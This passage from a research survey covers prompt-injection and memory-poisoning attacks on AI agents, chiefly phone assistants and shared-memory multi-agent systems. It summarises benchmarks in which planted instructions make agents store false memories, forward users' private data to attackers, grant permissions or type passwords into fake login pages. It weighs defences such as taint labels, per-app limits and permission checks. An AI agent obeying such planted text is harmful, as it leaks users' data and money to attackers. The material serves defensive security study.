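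|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 79% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 60% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 89% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65.0% | 82% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 80% | 76% |

All six models stored false memories more often when the assistant itself decided what to save, up to 97% for GPT-5.4. The attack succeeded over all three steps in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

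The last column matters most for a compromised app agent, because a shop agent with write access can save a false memory directly. An attacker who only plants a document has to get a model to store the memory, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to do. Write access removes almost all of Claude's protection, because the model acted on 60% of the false memories it retrieved. The attacker can also word the entry so that a search finds it more easily, as Pulipaka and colleagues did by rewriting their false memories to resemble requests the user was likely to make.

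On the public websites of three assistants, the researchers also tried attacks that had already worked. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The attacks were hand-picked, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

Telling models not to save anything from outside documents gave uneven protection. On Kimi-K2.6, one carefully optimised instruction cut the storage rate for false preferences and opinions to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% once the attack was adapted to it.

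Another benchmark, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), found an average success rate of about 50% across two agents and six classes of memory attack. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), however, that figure measures only whether the attack wrote an entry to memory, not whether the entry affected the agent's later behaviour.

### An instruction that waits for the right topic

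Das and colleagues studied how long a planted instruction stays effective. They simulated an assistant that reads and sends email, and the attacker could only send it a message. When the assistant read the inbox, an instruction from that message ended up in its long-term memory. After up to 100 harmless sessions, the user raised a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and the instruction told the assistant to forward the user's message to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker received all the personal details in the user's message.

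Ready-made injections often fail against current models, so an automated search rewrote each attack email for up to 40 rounds. The researchers then tested the best version on new cases, with 60 runs behind each of these rates:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A list of facts that the assistant edits | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a second model extracts (Mem0) | 80% | 85% |
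| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| The recent history, kept in full | 100% | 60% |

These are the rates after 100 harmless sessions, and Das and colleagues found no steady decline between 0 and 100 sessions. The result depended heavily on the order of the sessions. When they shuffled the harmless sessions 20 times for the full-history memory, 14 runs reached 100% and the other six were much lower.

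The attack requires a memory store, a way to read untrusted content and a way to send data out. Das and colleagues gave all three to one assistant. On a phone with per-app agents, the shop agent would read sellers' messages and the messaging agent would send texts, but a shared memory would still connect them.

### One memory across several domains

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the setup closest to a memory store that serves several apps. An agent worked through long series of tasks in four domains: office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Each domain had its own data and tools, but all four shared one memory. The attacker's text appeared in only one tool result, and the researchers followed it through the later tasks. They compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent.

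The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The optimised attack used text that a second model had refined for the particular memory system.

| Memory system | One domain, basic attack | One domain, optimised attack | Four domains, after about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
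| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The success of an attack depends heavily on how the memory system processes text. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relationships, which did not include that text. Letta always shows the agent its core memory, so an instruction stored there stays effective. After 50 ordinary conversations, however, the attacker's text seldom reached core memory.

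Many genuine entries in a store thus offer some protection, because they compete with the false one. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also found that correct and relevant memories made it harder to inject false ones into GPT-4o-mini. But even a low success rate adds up over many tasks. With Memora, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks in the last column but succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs.

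In four of the five systems, an instruction aimed at one domain also took effect during tasks in another, but less often, mainly because the agent was less likely to follow it and partly because it retrieved it less often. This is little reassurance in the case of Ana's account, because the shop agent writes that entry specifically for payments, so it will be relevant when the banking agent looks for it. MemoryDojo used a single agent for all four domains, and an agent that works only in a banking app might be more or less cautious about a note from elsewhere.

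### Checking permission at the point of action

If a false entry can survive this long, a safer place to stop the attack may be just before the harmful action. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested such a check in a system of four agents:

1. The Supervisor, a fixed program, passes the task along in a set order.
2. The Researcher retrieves information.
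3. The Validator reviews the request and approves or rejects it.
4. The Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records.

The agents communicate through a shared record of the task. The researchers ran 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks, each with three random seeds. In the attack they call memory poisoning, a compromised Validator writes a forged approval into the shared record. This happens within one task, so the experiment does not test attacks that take effect days or weeks later.

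Without a further check, the Executor carried out the unsafe action in all 72 trials (24 tasks with three seeds each). With the check, it carried out none, and all the safe tasks still went through. The Validator approved every unsafe request in both conditions, so Safin and colleagues report separate rates for bypassed reviews and unsafe actions, which were 100% and 0% with the check. Measuring only the Validator would have made the defence look like a complete failure.

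The Executor first requires a signed token that is valid for one task, one set of resources and one use, then checks the action against a separate policy. When Safin and colleagues tested each part alone, the policy blocked every unsafe request and the token blocked none. They had given the attacker the secret key, which both creates and verifies tokens in this kind of signature, so the compromised Validator could produce a new, valid token for each unsafe request. They write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The policy worked because it evaluated each request without relying on the Validator's approval. The token might well help against an attacker without the key, but they did not test that.

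The experiment's design makes the perfect score less impressive. The compromised Validator was a script that always approved, so its 100% rate was guaranteed. The researchers derived the main policy from the same labels they used to grade the results, so the 0% rate was almost certain as long as the software worked. They also wrote a second policy without the labels, listing which actions are allowed on which resources, and it blocked every unsafe action too. But the same team wrote both that policy and the tasks, and the two policies agreed on all 60 tasks. The comparison of token and policy used only one seed.

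A second attack tested a real model's judgement. The Researcher retrieved a document with a forged approval, and the Validator, a Gemma 4 model, had to assess it. The Validator never approved an unsafe task, even without the check, but the forged approval led it to reject 49% of the safe ones. Adding a model that removes such claims before the Validator reads them cut wrongful rejections to 7%, but the Validator then approved three of the 72 unsafe requests. The check blocked all three. These are the only cases in which the check stopped a mistake by a real model.

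On a phone, the equivalent would be a fixed check on every transfer the banking agent attempts. A policy that covers only actions and resources would not protect the user's money, because the user did ask for a payment. The transfer is therefore allowed, and only the account number is wrong. The policy also has to restrict where the recipient's account number may come from.

### Limiting an agent after it reads tainted memory

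A taint label can carry that information from the day an agent writes an entry to the day another reads it. Das and colleagues tested a simple version with four rules:

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads untrusted content or retrieves a tainted entry.
2. It then stays tainted until it ends.
3. Every entry written in a tainted session is tainted.
4. A tainted session cannot send anything out.

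The delayed attack therefore cannot succeed. The assistant stored the attacker's instruction after reading an untrusted email, so the entry is tainted. The instruction can only work if a later session retrieves it, but retrieving it taints that session and blocks sending. The proof assumes that the labels are complete, so it fails if tainted text is stored in an entry without a label.

Das and colleagues measured the cost of this policy and three alternatives on seven kinds of ordinary task. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable past conversations:

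| Rule | Attack success | Average success on ordinary tasks | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | – |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing once a session has read email | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything from emails |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Longer entries |
| Block sending from tainted sessions | 0% | 71% | Reading email and then replying |

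The strictest policy makes some everyday tasks impossible, which the averages don't show. On a phone, it would block the delivery task, which requires reading an order page and then texting Ana.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to attacks that spread by themselves. In such an attack, an agent saves an attacker's text, reads it again later as part of its routine, and passes it on to other agents, which do the same. Zha and Wang argue that the danger comes at the second reading, when the text can influence an agent with the power to act. Under their defence, an agent that has read untrusted content may still summarise or extract information, but the defence blocks actions such as sending messages, changing permissions or writing to trusted memory, or requires approval for them. The agent regains these abilities only after it starts with a fresh context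 or an outside check clears the content. They report that this blocked every attack they had demonstrated on the framework where they tried it, but they have not published figures for the delay it causes.

They also divide the memory into a candidate store and trusted memory. Agents may write anything to the candidate store, but no agent loads it automatically. An entry moves to trusted memory only if it passes fixed tests of its format, source, scope, authority and lifetime. Ana's supposed account number could easily pass the format test, but the source test should reject it if someone has specified that payment details may not come from a shop.

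Labelling individual values may avoid most of the loss in ordinary task performance. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that permanently records an entry's origin when an agent writes it. The defence blocks the use of a value of untrusted origin in a consequential action unless a separate step has raised the value's authority. The paper repeated four published attacks, including Trojan Hippo, on eight models. None of 1,152 attempts succeeded with the defence, compared with 38.2% without one, and the agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks in both conditions. A model that judged the content of entries still let 43.8% of the Trojan Hippo attacks through. Labelling suits the false account example because the number has to appear in the transfer exactly as the shop agent wrote it. It would be harder to apply to a misleading opinion that the banking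 agent restates in its own words.

### What the remedies cost

Designers can combine several remedies, each of which takes away some of the convenience of a shared memory.

| Remedy | Effect on the false account number | Cost in personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each app | The banking agent never sees it | Agents cannot use what others have learned |
| Source labels | The banking agent's software can reject it | Small for labelled values, large for labelled sessions |
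| Approval before writing | The user may notice it | Interruptions, and useful facts that go unsaved |
| Expiry | It disappears if no payment comes first | The user has to repeat preferences |
| Rollback | An investigator can remove it afterwards | Genuine entries may disappear with it |

Separate stores protect best, as long as the coordinator does not copy entries between them, but they could make the assistant worse at using what it knows about the user. In Lum and Zhang's tests, GPT-4o's use of the user's profile scored 4.69 on a five-point scale with shared memory and 1.05 with private memories only. This gap exaggerates the loss, partly because the private version also lacked other improvements, including a rule that made the assistant wait for new entries to finish saving. The questions were also deliberately vague, such as "What should I focus on next?", and separate stores would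 not affect a specific request, such as one for a delivery date.

A middle course is to keep entries private unless someone shares them. Zou and colleagues' follow-up to Aura, which also labels memory by origin, requires explicit authorisation for sharing and never shares highly sensitive entries automatically. Restricting who can read an entry does not ensure that it is true, and Lum and Zhang acknowledge that a malicious agent can still write falsehoods to the shared part of memory under their visibility rules. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) therefore adds checks when an agent writes an entry, when an entry moves from a private to a shared store, and when another agent retrieves or reuses it.

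Source labels work only if they stay attached when an agent processes the text. Agents regularly summarise their memory to save space, and *Compaction Laundering* describes how a summary can destroy the record of where a statement came from. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker's suggestion can then circulate among agents as established practice. Under Denning's rule for combined data, a safe summary would have to carry the most restrictive label among its sources.

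Approval suits payment details better than most other entries, because payment details change rarely and an error is expensive. The dialog would have to name the source, because "Save this account for Ana?" looks harmless, while "The shop app wants to save an account for Ana" should make most people suspicious. *PerMIT* (2026) builds such a confirmation step into the memory itself. But if users had to approve every preference, they would again tire of approving requests.

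Expiry is a weak defence on its own. Trojan Hippo still worked after 100 sessions, so deleting memories after several months would hardly hinder it, and deleting them after a few days would make memory much less useful. Zha and Wang use short lifetimes for notes that belong to a single task, where the user loses little. The delivery date, for instance, can expire once the parcel has arrived.

Rollback depends on good records. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each entry and every later change to it, so that an investigator can isolate everything the shop agent wrote. Removing the original entry may not be enough. In MemoryDojo's test of the optimised attack on A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that brought back the attacker's text included material that the system had written or rewritten after the original entry. An agent's report that it has deleted something does not prove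 the deletion, so *MemSecBench* (2026) judges a repair by what remains in the store. Rolling back memory also does not reverse a payment that has already gone through.

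## Tests of malicious apps against phone agents

The experiments on coordinators and shared memory used assistants on computers, but researchers have also attacked agents that operate phones. Most of these phone agents could open any app, and only their own judgement kept them from carrying data between apps. None of the studies repeated its attacks on agents restricted to one app by separate software, so any claim about what that restriction would have changed is an inference from how each attack worked.

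### How MobiBound tests a malicious app

The largest of these tests uses MobiBound, a framework that Wu and colleagues built around the trick described earlier, in which a malicious app requires data from elsewhere on the phone before completing the user's task. The user makes an ordinary request, such as checking an order's status, and never mentions the data. The attacker controls only the malicious app.

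The data can reach the malicious app in three ways:

- **Retyping.** The agent opens another app, reads the data, returns and types it in. In one case, it copied the payee, amount, time and ID of a payment from the payment app Alipay. Wu and colleagues call this agent-mediated data reconstruction.
- **Sharing.** The agent uses a transfer function that the phone already offers, such as the share menu or copy and paste. In one case, it sent a Google Keep note that contained travel dates, a home address and a phone number. The agent doesn't have to read everything it sends. The paper's term is native-channel delivery.
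- **Granting access.** The agent approves a permission or selects a file, and the malicious app then reads the data itself. In one case, the app read several people's names and numbers from the phone's contacts. This access can outlast the task. The paper calls it authority acquisition.

The tests covered 11 kinds of private data: contacts, calendars, photos and videos, audio files, documents, location, health data, motion-sensor data, text messages, call logs and whatever an app keeps in its own storage. Combining these with the routes available on each platform gave 83 scenarios, of which 34 were on Android, 28 on iOS and 21 on HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. Nine agents ran on Android, seven on iOS and four on HarmonyOS. With five language models and five repeats, that makes

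(34 × 9 + 28 × 7 + 21 × 4) × 5 × 5 = 14,650 trials

Each trial ran on a real phone and ended after at most 30 steps or ten minutes. Wu and colleagues placed known data in the source app beforehand and counted an attack as successful only if that data reached the malicious app. If the attack involved getting the agent to grant a permission, the malicious app also had to use that permission to read the data. An attack did not count as successful if the agent planned to hand over a card number but failed to complete the steps.

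### Results by model, agent and platform

The malicious app obtained the data in 13,835 of the 14,650 trials, or 94.44%. The model made some difference:

| Model | Retyping | Sharing | Granting access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.8% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.4% | 83.6% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 98.7% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
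| DeepSeek V4 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| All models | 95.1% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 94.4% |

The agent software mattered much less, with rates for individual agents on each platform ranging only from 92.5% to 96.4%. The platforms also had similar rates, at 94.0% for Android, 94.4% for iOS and 96.0% for HarmonyOS. The test included none of the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which might refuse more often.

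The sandbox always kept the malicious app out of other apps' private storage, but the app still obtained data stored there in 466 of 500 trials by retyping and in 450 of 500 by sharing.

Wu and colleagues count every disclosure beyond the user's request as unauthorised. This standard is strict, because shops sometimes need an account number to pay a refund, and some users would have entered it themselves. Users seem less likely to share a bank balance or a whole address book to check the status of an order.

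### Why so many attempts succeeded

Wu and colleagues made changes to the malicious app and repeated 391 cases in which one of the agents, Open-AutoGLM, had disclosed the data.

| Change to the malicious app | Cases that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| It shows its instructions as an image | 94.4% |
| It lets the task continue without the data | 51.9% |
| It blocks the task but gives no instructions | 1.8% |

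The attack rarely worked without the instructions, and they were nearly twice as effective when the app also blocked the task. A seller who plants text in an honest shop app can supply instructions but usually cannot withhold the order status, so the 94% figure overstates the danger from planted text.

Studies of planted text report lower rates. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in emails, posts, files and similar content for 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps. Attacks on the six agents tested succeeded in 40.4% to 66.9% of the tasks in which the agent reached the planted text. An earlier benchmark, *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), found that third-party content misled seven agents in 28.8% of cases on average. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the comparison is only rough.

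When an attempt in MobiBound failed, the agent had often tried to comply. Of the 815 unsuccessful trials, 458 ended because the agent ran out of steps or got stuck repeating an action. In 274 trials, the agent said it would not continue. In the other 83, it cancelled or denied an operation, and 73 of these operations involved granting access. Agents clearly refused in only 357 of 14,650 trials, or 2.4%.

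### A per-app limit written as an instruction

Wu and colleagues tried one defence that is very close to a per-app limit written in words. They added a sentence to the user's request that told the agent to use only the current app's data and permissions, and included the instruction "do not grant additional permissions or obtain my personal data from other apps". They tested this and four other defences on Open-AutoGLM with all five models, in 415 runs per setting. The table gives the share of runs in which the malicious app still obtained the data.

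| Defence | Retyping | Sharing | Granting access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Per-app rule in the user's request | 76.4% | 73.3% | 14.7% | 50.1% |
| Least-privilege rule in the system prompt | 91.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Both rules | 67.3% | 71.9% | 20.0% | 49.4% |
| Check that each action fits the task | 94.5% | 93.3% | 44.1% | 73.5% |
| Check on permissions and data flows | 80.0% | 81.5% | 44.1% | 65.8% |

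The per-app rule stopped most permission grants, but about three quarters of the attempts at retyping and sharing still succeeded. Approving a permission is a distinct act named in the rule, while reading a number and typing it into a form looks like ordinary work, especially when the app labels it as verification.

Explaining least privilege and data minimisation in the system prompt, and instructing the agent to follow both, had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that general principles do not reliably help a model separate what the user authorised from what the app requests. This counts against designs like MobileSteward, whose app agents are specialised only through their prompts.

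The written rules also affected models differently. The rule in the user's request cut the rate to 18% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but only to 67% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Adding the system prompt lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43% but raised it for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 60% to 72%.

The remaining three of the eight defence settings hid the source app's content from the agent. These tests used GPT-5.6 Luna and source apps that the researchers had built, since they could not reconfigure the phone's own apps. Blocking screenshots reduced the overall success rate from 98.5% to 54.0%. It stopped every attempt on HarmonyOS and more than half of those on Android, but had no effect on iOS, where the control reacts to screen recording and mirroring but doesn't generally prevent single screenshots. Filtering the structured description of the screen that accessibility services receive made no difference on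 its own, and adding it to blocked screenshots didn't reduce the rate further. Many agents can get the same content through more than one channel.

### What an enforced limit would change

If conventional software instead stopped the shop agent from acting in any app but the shop, the effect on MobiBound's attacks would depend on the route the data takes. MobiBound did not test such a limit, so the conclusions below are inferences.

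#### Retyping

The shop agent cannot open the banking app to copy a balance, but it can ask the coordinator for one. Even an honest shop agent may do so by reporting that the shop app requires the balance to verify a refund.

The coordinator would then be in much the same position as the single agents in MobiBound, with a stalled task and an apparently simple way to restart it. It would have less information than they did, because it would read the shop agent's summary instead of the app's own page, and a summary can remove the signs of an attack, as happened in the OMNI-LEAK experiments. But it might also treat a delivery question that requires a bank balance as suspicious. Because of these differences, MobiBound's 94% can't be used as an estimate for this route. If the coordinator follows a plan that doesn't include the banking agent, the shop app gets no balance, but the user's refund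 question goes unanswered.

#### The share menu and the clipboard

An agent has to open Google Keep to send the travel note. The shop agent can't, but a notes agent can if the coordinator tells it to. The notes agent would then open the share menu and choose the malicious app. It might do this without operating that app, so a rule about which app it may operate does not determine where the note goes.

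In Android's security model, choosing a target in the share menu is one of the consents that protect shared data. If an agent chooses the target, that consent no longer comes from the user. The software that limits the agent would have to treat each recipient in the menu as a separate destination and allow only those the task requires.

The clipboard is a less conspicuous way for data to leak between apps. Suppose the banking agent copies an account number for a transfer, or the user copies a one-time code. If all apps share one clipboard, the shop agent can later paste its contents into the shop's search box. The data has then moved between apps even though each agent acted only in its own. A separate clipboard for each app agent would prevent this. Clearing a shared clipboard between steps would also help, as long as no two agents work at the same time.

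#### Permission dialogs and file pickers

A per-app limit may protect least against permission requests. The malicious shop app can open the permission dialog itself, so the shop agent sees it without leaving the app. If the software enforcing the limit treats a dialog as part of the app that opened it, the agent can tap "Allow". The shop app can then read the contacts directly, and restricting the agent no longer protects them. The limit would still block attacks that require the agent to open the phone's Settings app first.

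The software could instead treat every system dialog as outside the shop agent's app. The agent would then stop at each one, including dialogs the task needs, and the coordinator or the user would have to answer. If the coordinator answered, the shop app's explanation could influence the decision. Wu and colleagues recommend that the user confirm any wider access through an interface that the agent cannot operate.

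Pickers, the system windows for choosing a photo or a file, raise a similar problem. Access to one selected item is narrower than access to a whole category of data, but a shopping app's agent that is allowed to choose a photo of a damaged parcel can also choose a photo of a passport. Judging by the trial counts, 11 of MobiBound's 34 scenarios for granting access concerned selected items, and 23 concerned a whole category, such as all contacts.

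The agent also has to distinguish real dialogs from fake ones. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents with fake dialogs that an app draws inside its own window, which requires no special permission. A model that sees only the screen may not notice that they are fake. The operating system tracks which program each window belongs to, so the enforcing software should use that information and ignore the window's appearance. A fake "Allow" button gives the shop app no new permission, but a fake system prompt for a password could trick the agent into typing one.

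| Route | What an enforced per-app limit would block | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Retyping | Opening the source app | Asking the coordinator for the data |
| Share menu | Opening the source app | Getting the source app's own agent to share |
| Clipboard | Copying from the source app | Pasting what another agent or the user copied |
| Permission dialog | Changing permissions in Settings | Tapping "Allow" in a dialog the app raised |
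| File or photo picker | Browsing files in another app | Choosing any item the picker displays |

The enforced limit and the written rule partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The written rule worked best against granting access, which the enforced limit could do little to stop. It worked worst against retyping and sharing, which the limit would block in their direct form. However, the written rule does not help once an attacker has altered the agent software.

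### Agents that resisted and agents that got lost

An agent can have a low attack success rate because it is secure or because it isn't very capable. In *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by pairing their attacks with harmless tasks that needed similar skills. They report over 2,000 adversarial and benign trials on eight agents, with ten repeats for each combination of agent and attack. They assumed that the apps were honest and that the attacker could only place content in them, such as advertisements, messages or web pages.

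They recorded whether the agent saw the malicious content, whether it planned to follow it, and whether it completed the whole attack. These are the averages over the eight agents:

| Kind of attack | Noticed, out of 10 | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent ads and phishing pages | 9.8 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Installing an unwanted app despite warnings or permission dialogs | 8.9 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
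| Taking data from one app and sending it from another | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

One agent, Mobile-Agent-E, accounts for every completed attack in the last row. It completed 25 of its 30 attempts at moving data between apps. In one attack, a WhatsApp message contained an instruction to fetch a verification code for Alipay. In nine of ten trials, the agent opened the phone's text messages, found the code and sent it to the attacker. Mobile-Agent-E also completed all the harmless tasks. It divides its work among several agents in a hierarchy, so a multi-agent design alone does not contain an attack.

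Most of the other agents seem to have failed because they weren't capable enough to complete the attacks. M3A planned to follow the instructions in about seven of ten trials but always got stuck before the end. AutoDroid, DroidBot-GPT and AppAgent, which were designed to work in a single app, completed none of these attacks and rarely managed even the harmless email task, so we can learn little from their results about the value of per-app limits. T3A is the most likely to have actually resisted, because it completed the harmless email task every time and saw the planted instructions but never tried to follow them. It reads only a text description of the screen, which Du and colleagues think helped keep it focused on the user's request.

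Tests of AppAgent also show that an agent designed for one app can leave it. In one test, the user asked AppAgent to record a flight in a notes app, which displayed a full-screen ad with a button labelled as the start of the task. The button led to Google Play, where AppAgent installed a calendar app, opened it and granted it the permissions it requested in seven of ten trials. In another test, AppAgent downloaded software from outside the app store after Android warned that the file might be harmful.

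An enforced per-app limit would have stopped AppAgent at Google Play, but it would not have stopped a phishing page that opens within the notes app, since the agent would still be in its permitted app when it typed the user's text into the attacker's form. Attacks that began inside the app also succeeded more often. When Du and colleagues delivered the same fraudulent ad through different channels, a full-screen ad in the middle of a task succeeded in 93.75% of trials, against 12.5% for an email and 11.25% for a WhatsApp message.

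The agents in this study ran on older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and agents on newer models might complete attacks that these only started. Gemini 1.5 Pro's apparent immunity to the fraudulent ad was probably due to not processing the on-screen text at all, since it also ignored helpful advice there.

An agent can also look safer than it is because it never reaches the attack. Jin and colleagues point out that many benchmarks plant an attack on one particular page and count an agent as safe if it never opens that page. They first observe the route an agent takes and then place the attack along it. Chen and colleagues leave runs in which the agent never reaches the attack out of their calculation. MAI-UI-8B, the agent with the lowest attack success rate in their study, never reached the planted text in 53 of 142 tasks.

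### A screen and control channels that several apps share

So far, the attacker's content has come from the app the agent was using. But Android lets an app with the right permission draw over other apps, and an agent that reads the whole screen will also read whatever that app draws. The shop app could then influence the calendar agent without sending a message through the coordinator. In the access matrix, a shared screen adds a path from the shop app to every agent that reads the screen.

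Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, measured this on real Android phones. While an agent carried out a task in the messaging app Telegram, an overlay from the browser Chrome told it to open Settings, find the phone's build number and include it in its response. They tested two agent frameworks with two models:

| Framework | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 10 of 20 attacks succeeded | 1 of 20 |
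| Mobile-Use | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few trials, but the choice of model clearly mattered. Enforcing a rule that the agent could only use Telegram would have stopped this attack, which required the agent to open Settings, but not an overlay with instructions to do something within Telegram, such as send the attacker a message.

Deivasigamani and colleagues also altered the app-specific guides that MobileRun's planning agent reads. This attack succeeded in all 20 trials across both models. On a phone with per-app agents, such guides would be another shared input. If each app's developer supplied one, a dishonest shop could use its guide to give the coordinator instructions before the shop agent started.

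In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined both the screen and the channels through which an agent receives screenshots and sends commands. They tested five open-source frameworks that control an Android phone from a computer, with a malicious app running on the phone. They ran each of seven attacks 20 times per framework, and where an attack applied to a framework, it worked in at least 18 of the 20 trials.

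| What the malicious app does | Special access it needs | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Shows text too faint for people to see | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| Puts text in parts of the image that the phone's corners or camera hide | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| Opens a fake login page in front of the real app | Accessibility service | 5 of 5 |
| Alters a screenshot before the agent receives it | Shared storage | 4, with a fifth harder to attack |
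| Listens to text the agent sends to the phone's keyboard | None | 3 of 5 |
| Reads text as the agent enters it | Accessibility service | 5 of 5 |
| Gets the agent's computer to run a command | Varies | 4 of 5 |

The faint-text test checked only whether the model could read a harmless sentence, so it did not measure how often an agent would obey an instruction hidden this way. The fake login page was a fuller test, and every framework tried to enter the user's credentials into it in all 20 trials.

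The fake login page is the clearest example of why an agent needs a boundary outside the model. Suppose a prompt tells an app agent to work only in the chat app WeChat, and a malicious app opens a copy of WeChat's login page in the foreground. The agent mistakes the copy for WeChat and types the password while following its instructions. Software that checks which app is in the foreground before each action could block the typing. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest a similar check, which compares the foreground app before and after each action. They note that Android gives third-party agents no trusted signal for distinguishing a real system dialog from an imitation.

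Such a check would not help against faint text or an altered screenshot, because the correct app stays in the foreground while the agent receives false information about it. An agent restricted to the messaging app could still text the wrong person.

The attacks on typed text bypass the agents' limits. If the banking agent enters an account number through a channel that other apps can read, the shop app obtains the number even though every agent behaved correctly and none opened a forbidden app. The system then fails the second test of containment.

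Several of these weaknesses have ordinary software fixes. Agents can stream screenshots directly instead of saving them where other apps can change them. The MobA framework does this, which made it harder to attack through its screenshots. Agents can also send typed text only to the intended keyboard app, though an accessibility service that the user has enabled could still read the text when it arrives.

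Asking the user to confirm risky actions is less reliable if the model decides when to ask, because false information on the screen can make a risky action look routine. Zhang, Xie and colleagues therefore want the action's effect to determine whether the user is asked. Giving each app agent a separate virtual display might keep other apps' overlays out of the agent's view, but none of these studies tested this.

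The results come from agents that control the phone through developer tools and accessibility services. Assistants that phone makers build in have different channels and protections. In *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025), instructions displayed on the screen worked against all five agent frameworks tested but failed against the system-level assistants.

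## What reports on shipped phone assistants show

The assistants that phone makers build in may resist on-screen instructions better than those open-source frameworks, but they also have deeper access to the phone. Three of them have enough public documentation or testing to examine: Google's Gemini on Android, Apple's Siri AI and ByteDance's Doubao. As far as this material shows, each is a single assistant that works across all the apps it can reach, rather than a set of agents each confined to one app.

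### How Gemini reaches apps

Gemini has three main ways to act in Android apps:

- **Connected Apps** are services that Gemini can call directly. One of them, Utilities, opens apps and websites, changes phone settings, and reads and answers notifications, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*.
- **AppFunctions** are the structured functions that app developers declare. In May 2026, Android still described their integration with Gemini as a private preview. But Gemini can already use them for calendar, notes and task apps on several manufacturers' phones, according to Google's *The Intelligent OS*.
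- **Screen automation** operates an app through its ordinary screens. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes it as a beta feature for Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones, so far only in the United States and Korea.

Gemini uses screen automation only when no connected app can do the job. It runs the target app in a virtual phone environment and keeps working if the user closes the chat. Gemini's screen automation probably uses the Computer Control framework, which also runs apps on a virtual display. Android allows one Computer Control session at a time, and the assistant works through the session's apps one after another.

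Phone assistants are designed partly to move data between apps. On the Galaxy S26, for example, a user can ask Gemini for photos and then have it text them to friends.

### Which of Gemini's limits are enforced

According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini can access only "the apps you allow it to work in". Google promised switches for individual apps later in 2026. The setting described on Google's help page covers screen automation as a whole, with options to allow it always, each time or never.

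Computer Control shows a system dialog when the assistant first tries to use a particular app. If that approval lasts, the assistant may not need further consent to use a banking app that the user once approved for another errand. The assistant also chooses which apps to request, so in the delivery task, a seller's message could mislead Gemini into requesting a new session that includes the banking app.

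The list of apps restricts only the screen session. Outside that session, Gemini can still use Utilities and the other Connected Apps, and Google warns that Gemini can share with them information from a chat. Gemini may therefore still be able to reach an app that isn't on the list through Connected Apps.

Google also describes safeguards that seem to depend at least partly on the model. Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. It may hand control to the user for passwords, payment details and final purchases. Google says Gemini is designed to stay within the apps and actions relevant to the task, but does not explain what enforces this.

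Google's examples of prompt injection are an order placed without confirmation, a changed delivery address and a message sent through an app's chat function. All three can happen inside a single shopping app, so a per-app limit would not prevent them.

According to the help page, monitoring the task is the most important protection. Users can watch the virtual screen live, and a notification they can't dismiss stays visible while Gemini works, but many people will use the feature so that they can do something else. Android 17 may make supervision even harder. *Android's most powerful app permission* (Vargas, 2026) describes an unfinished permission that could let trusted apps control screen content while the phone is locked, with a clearer warning for the user.

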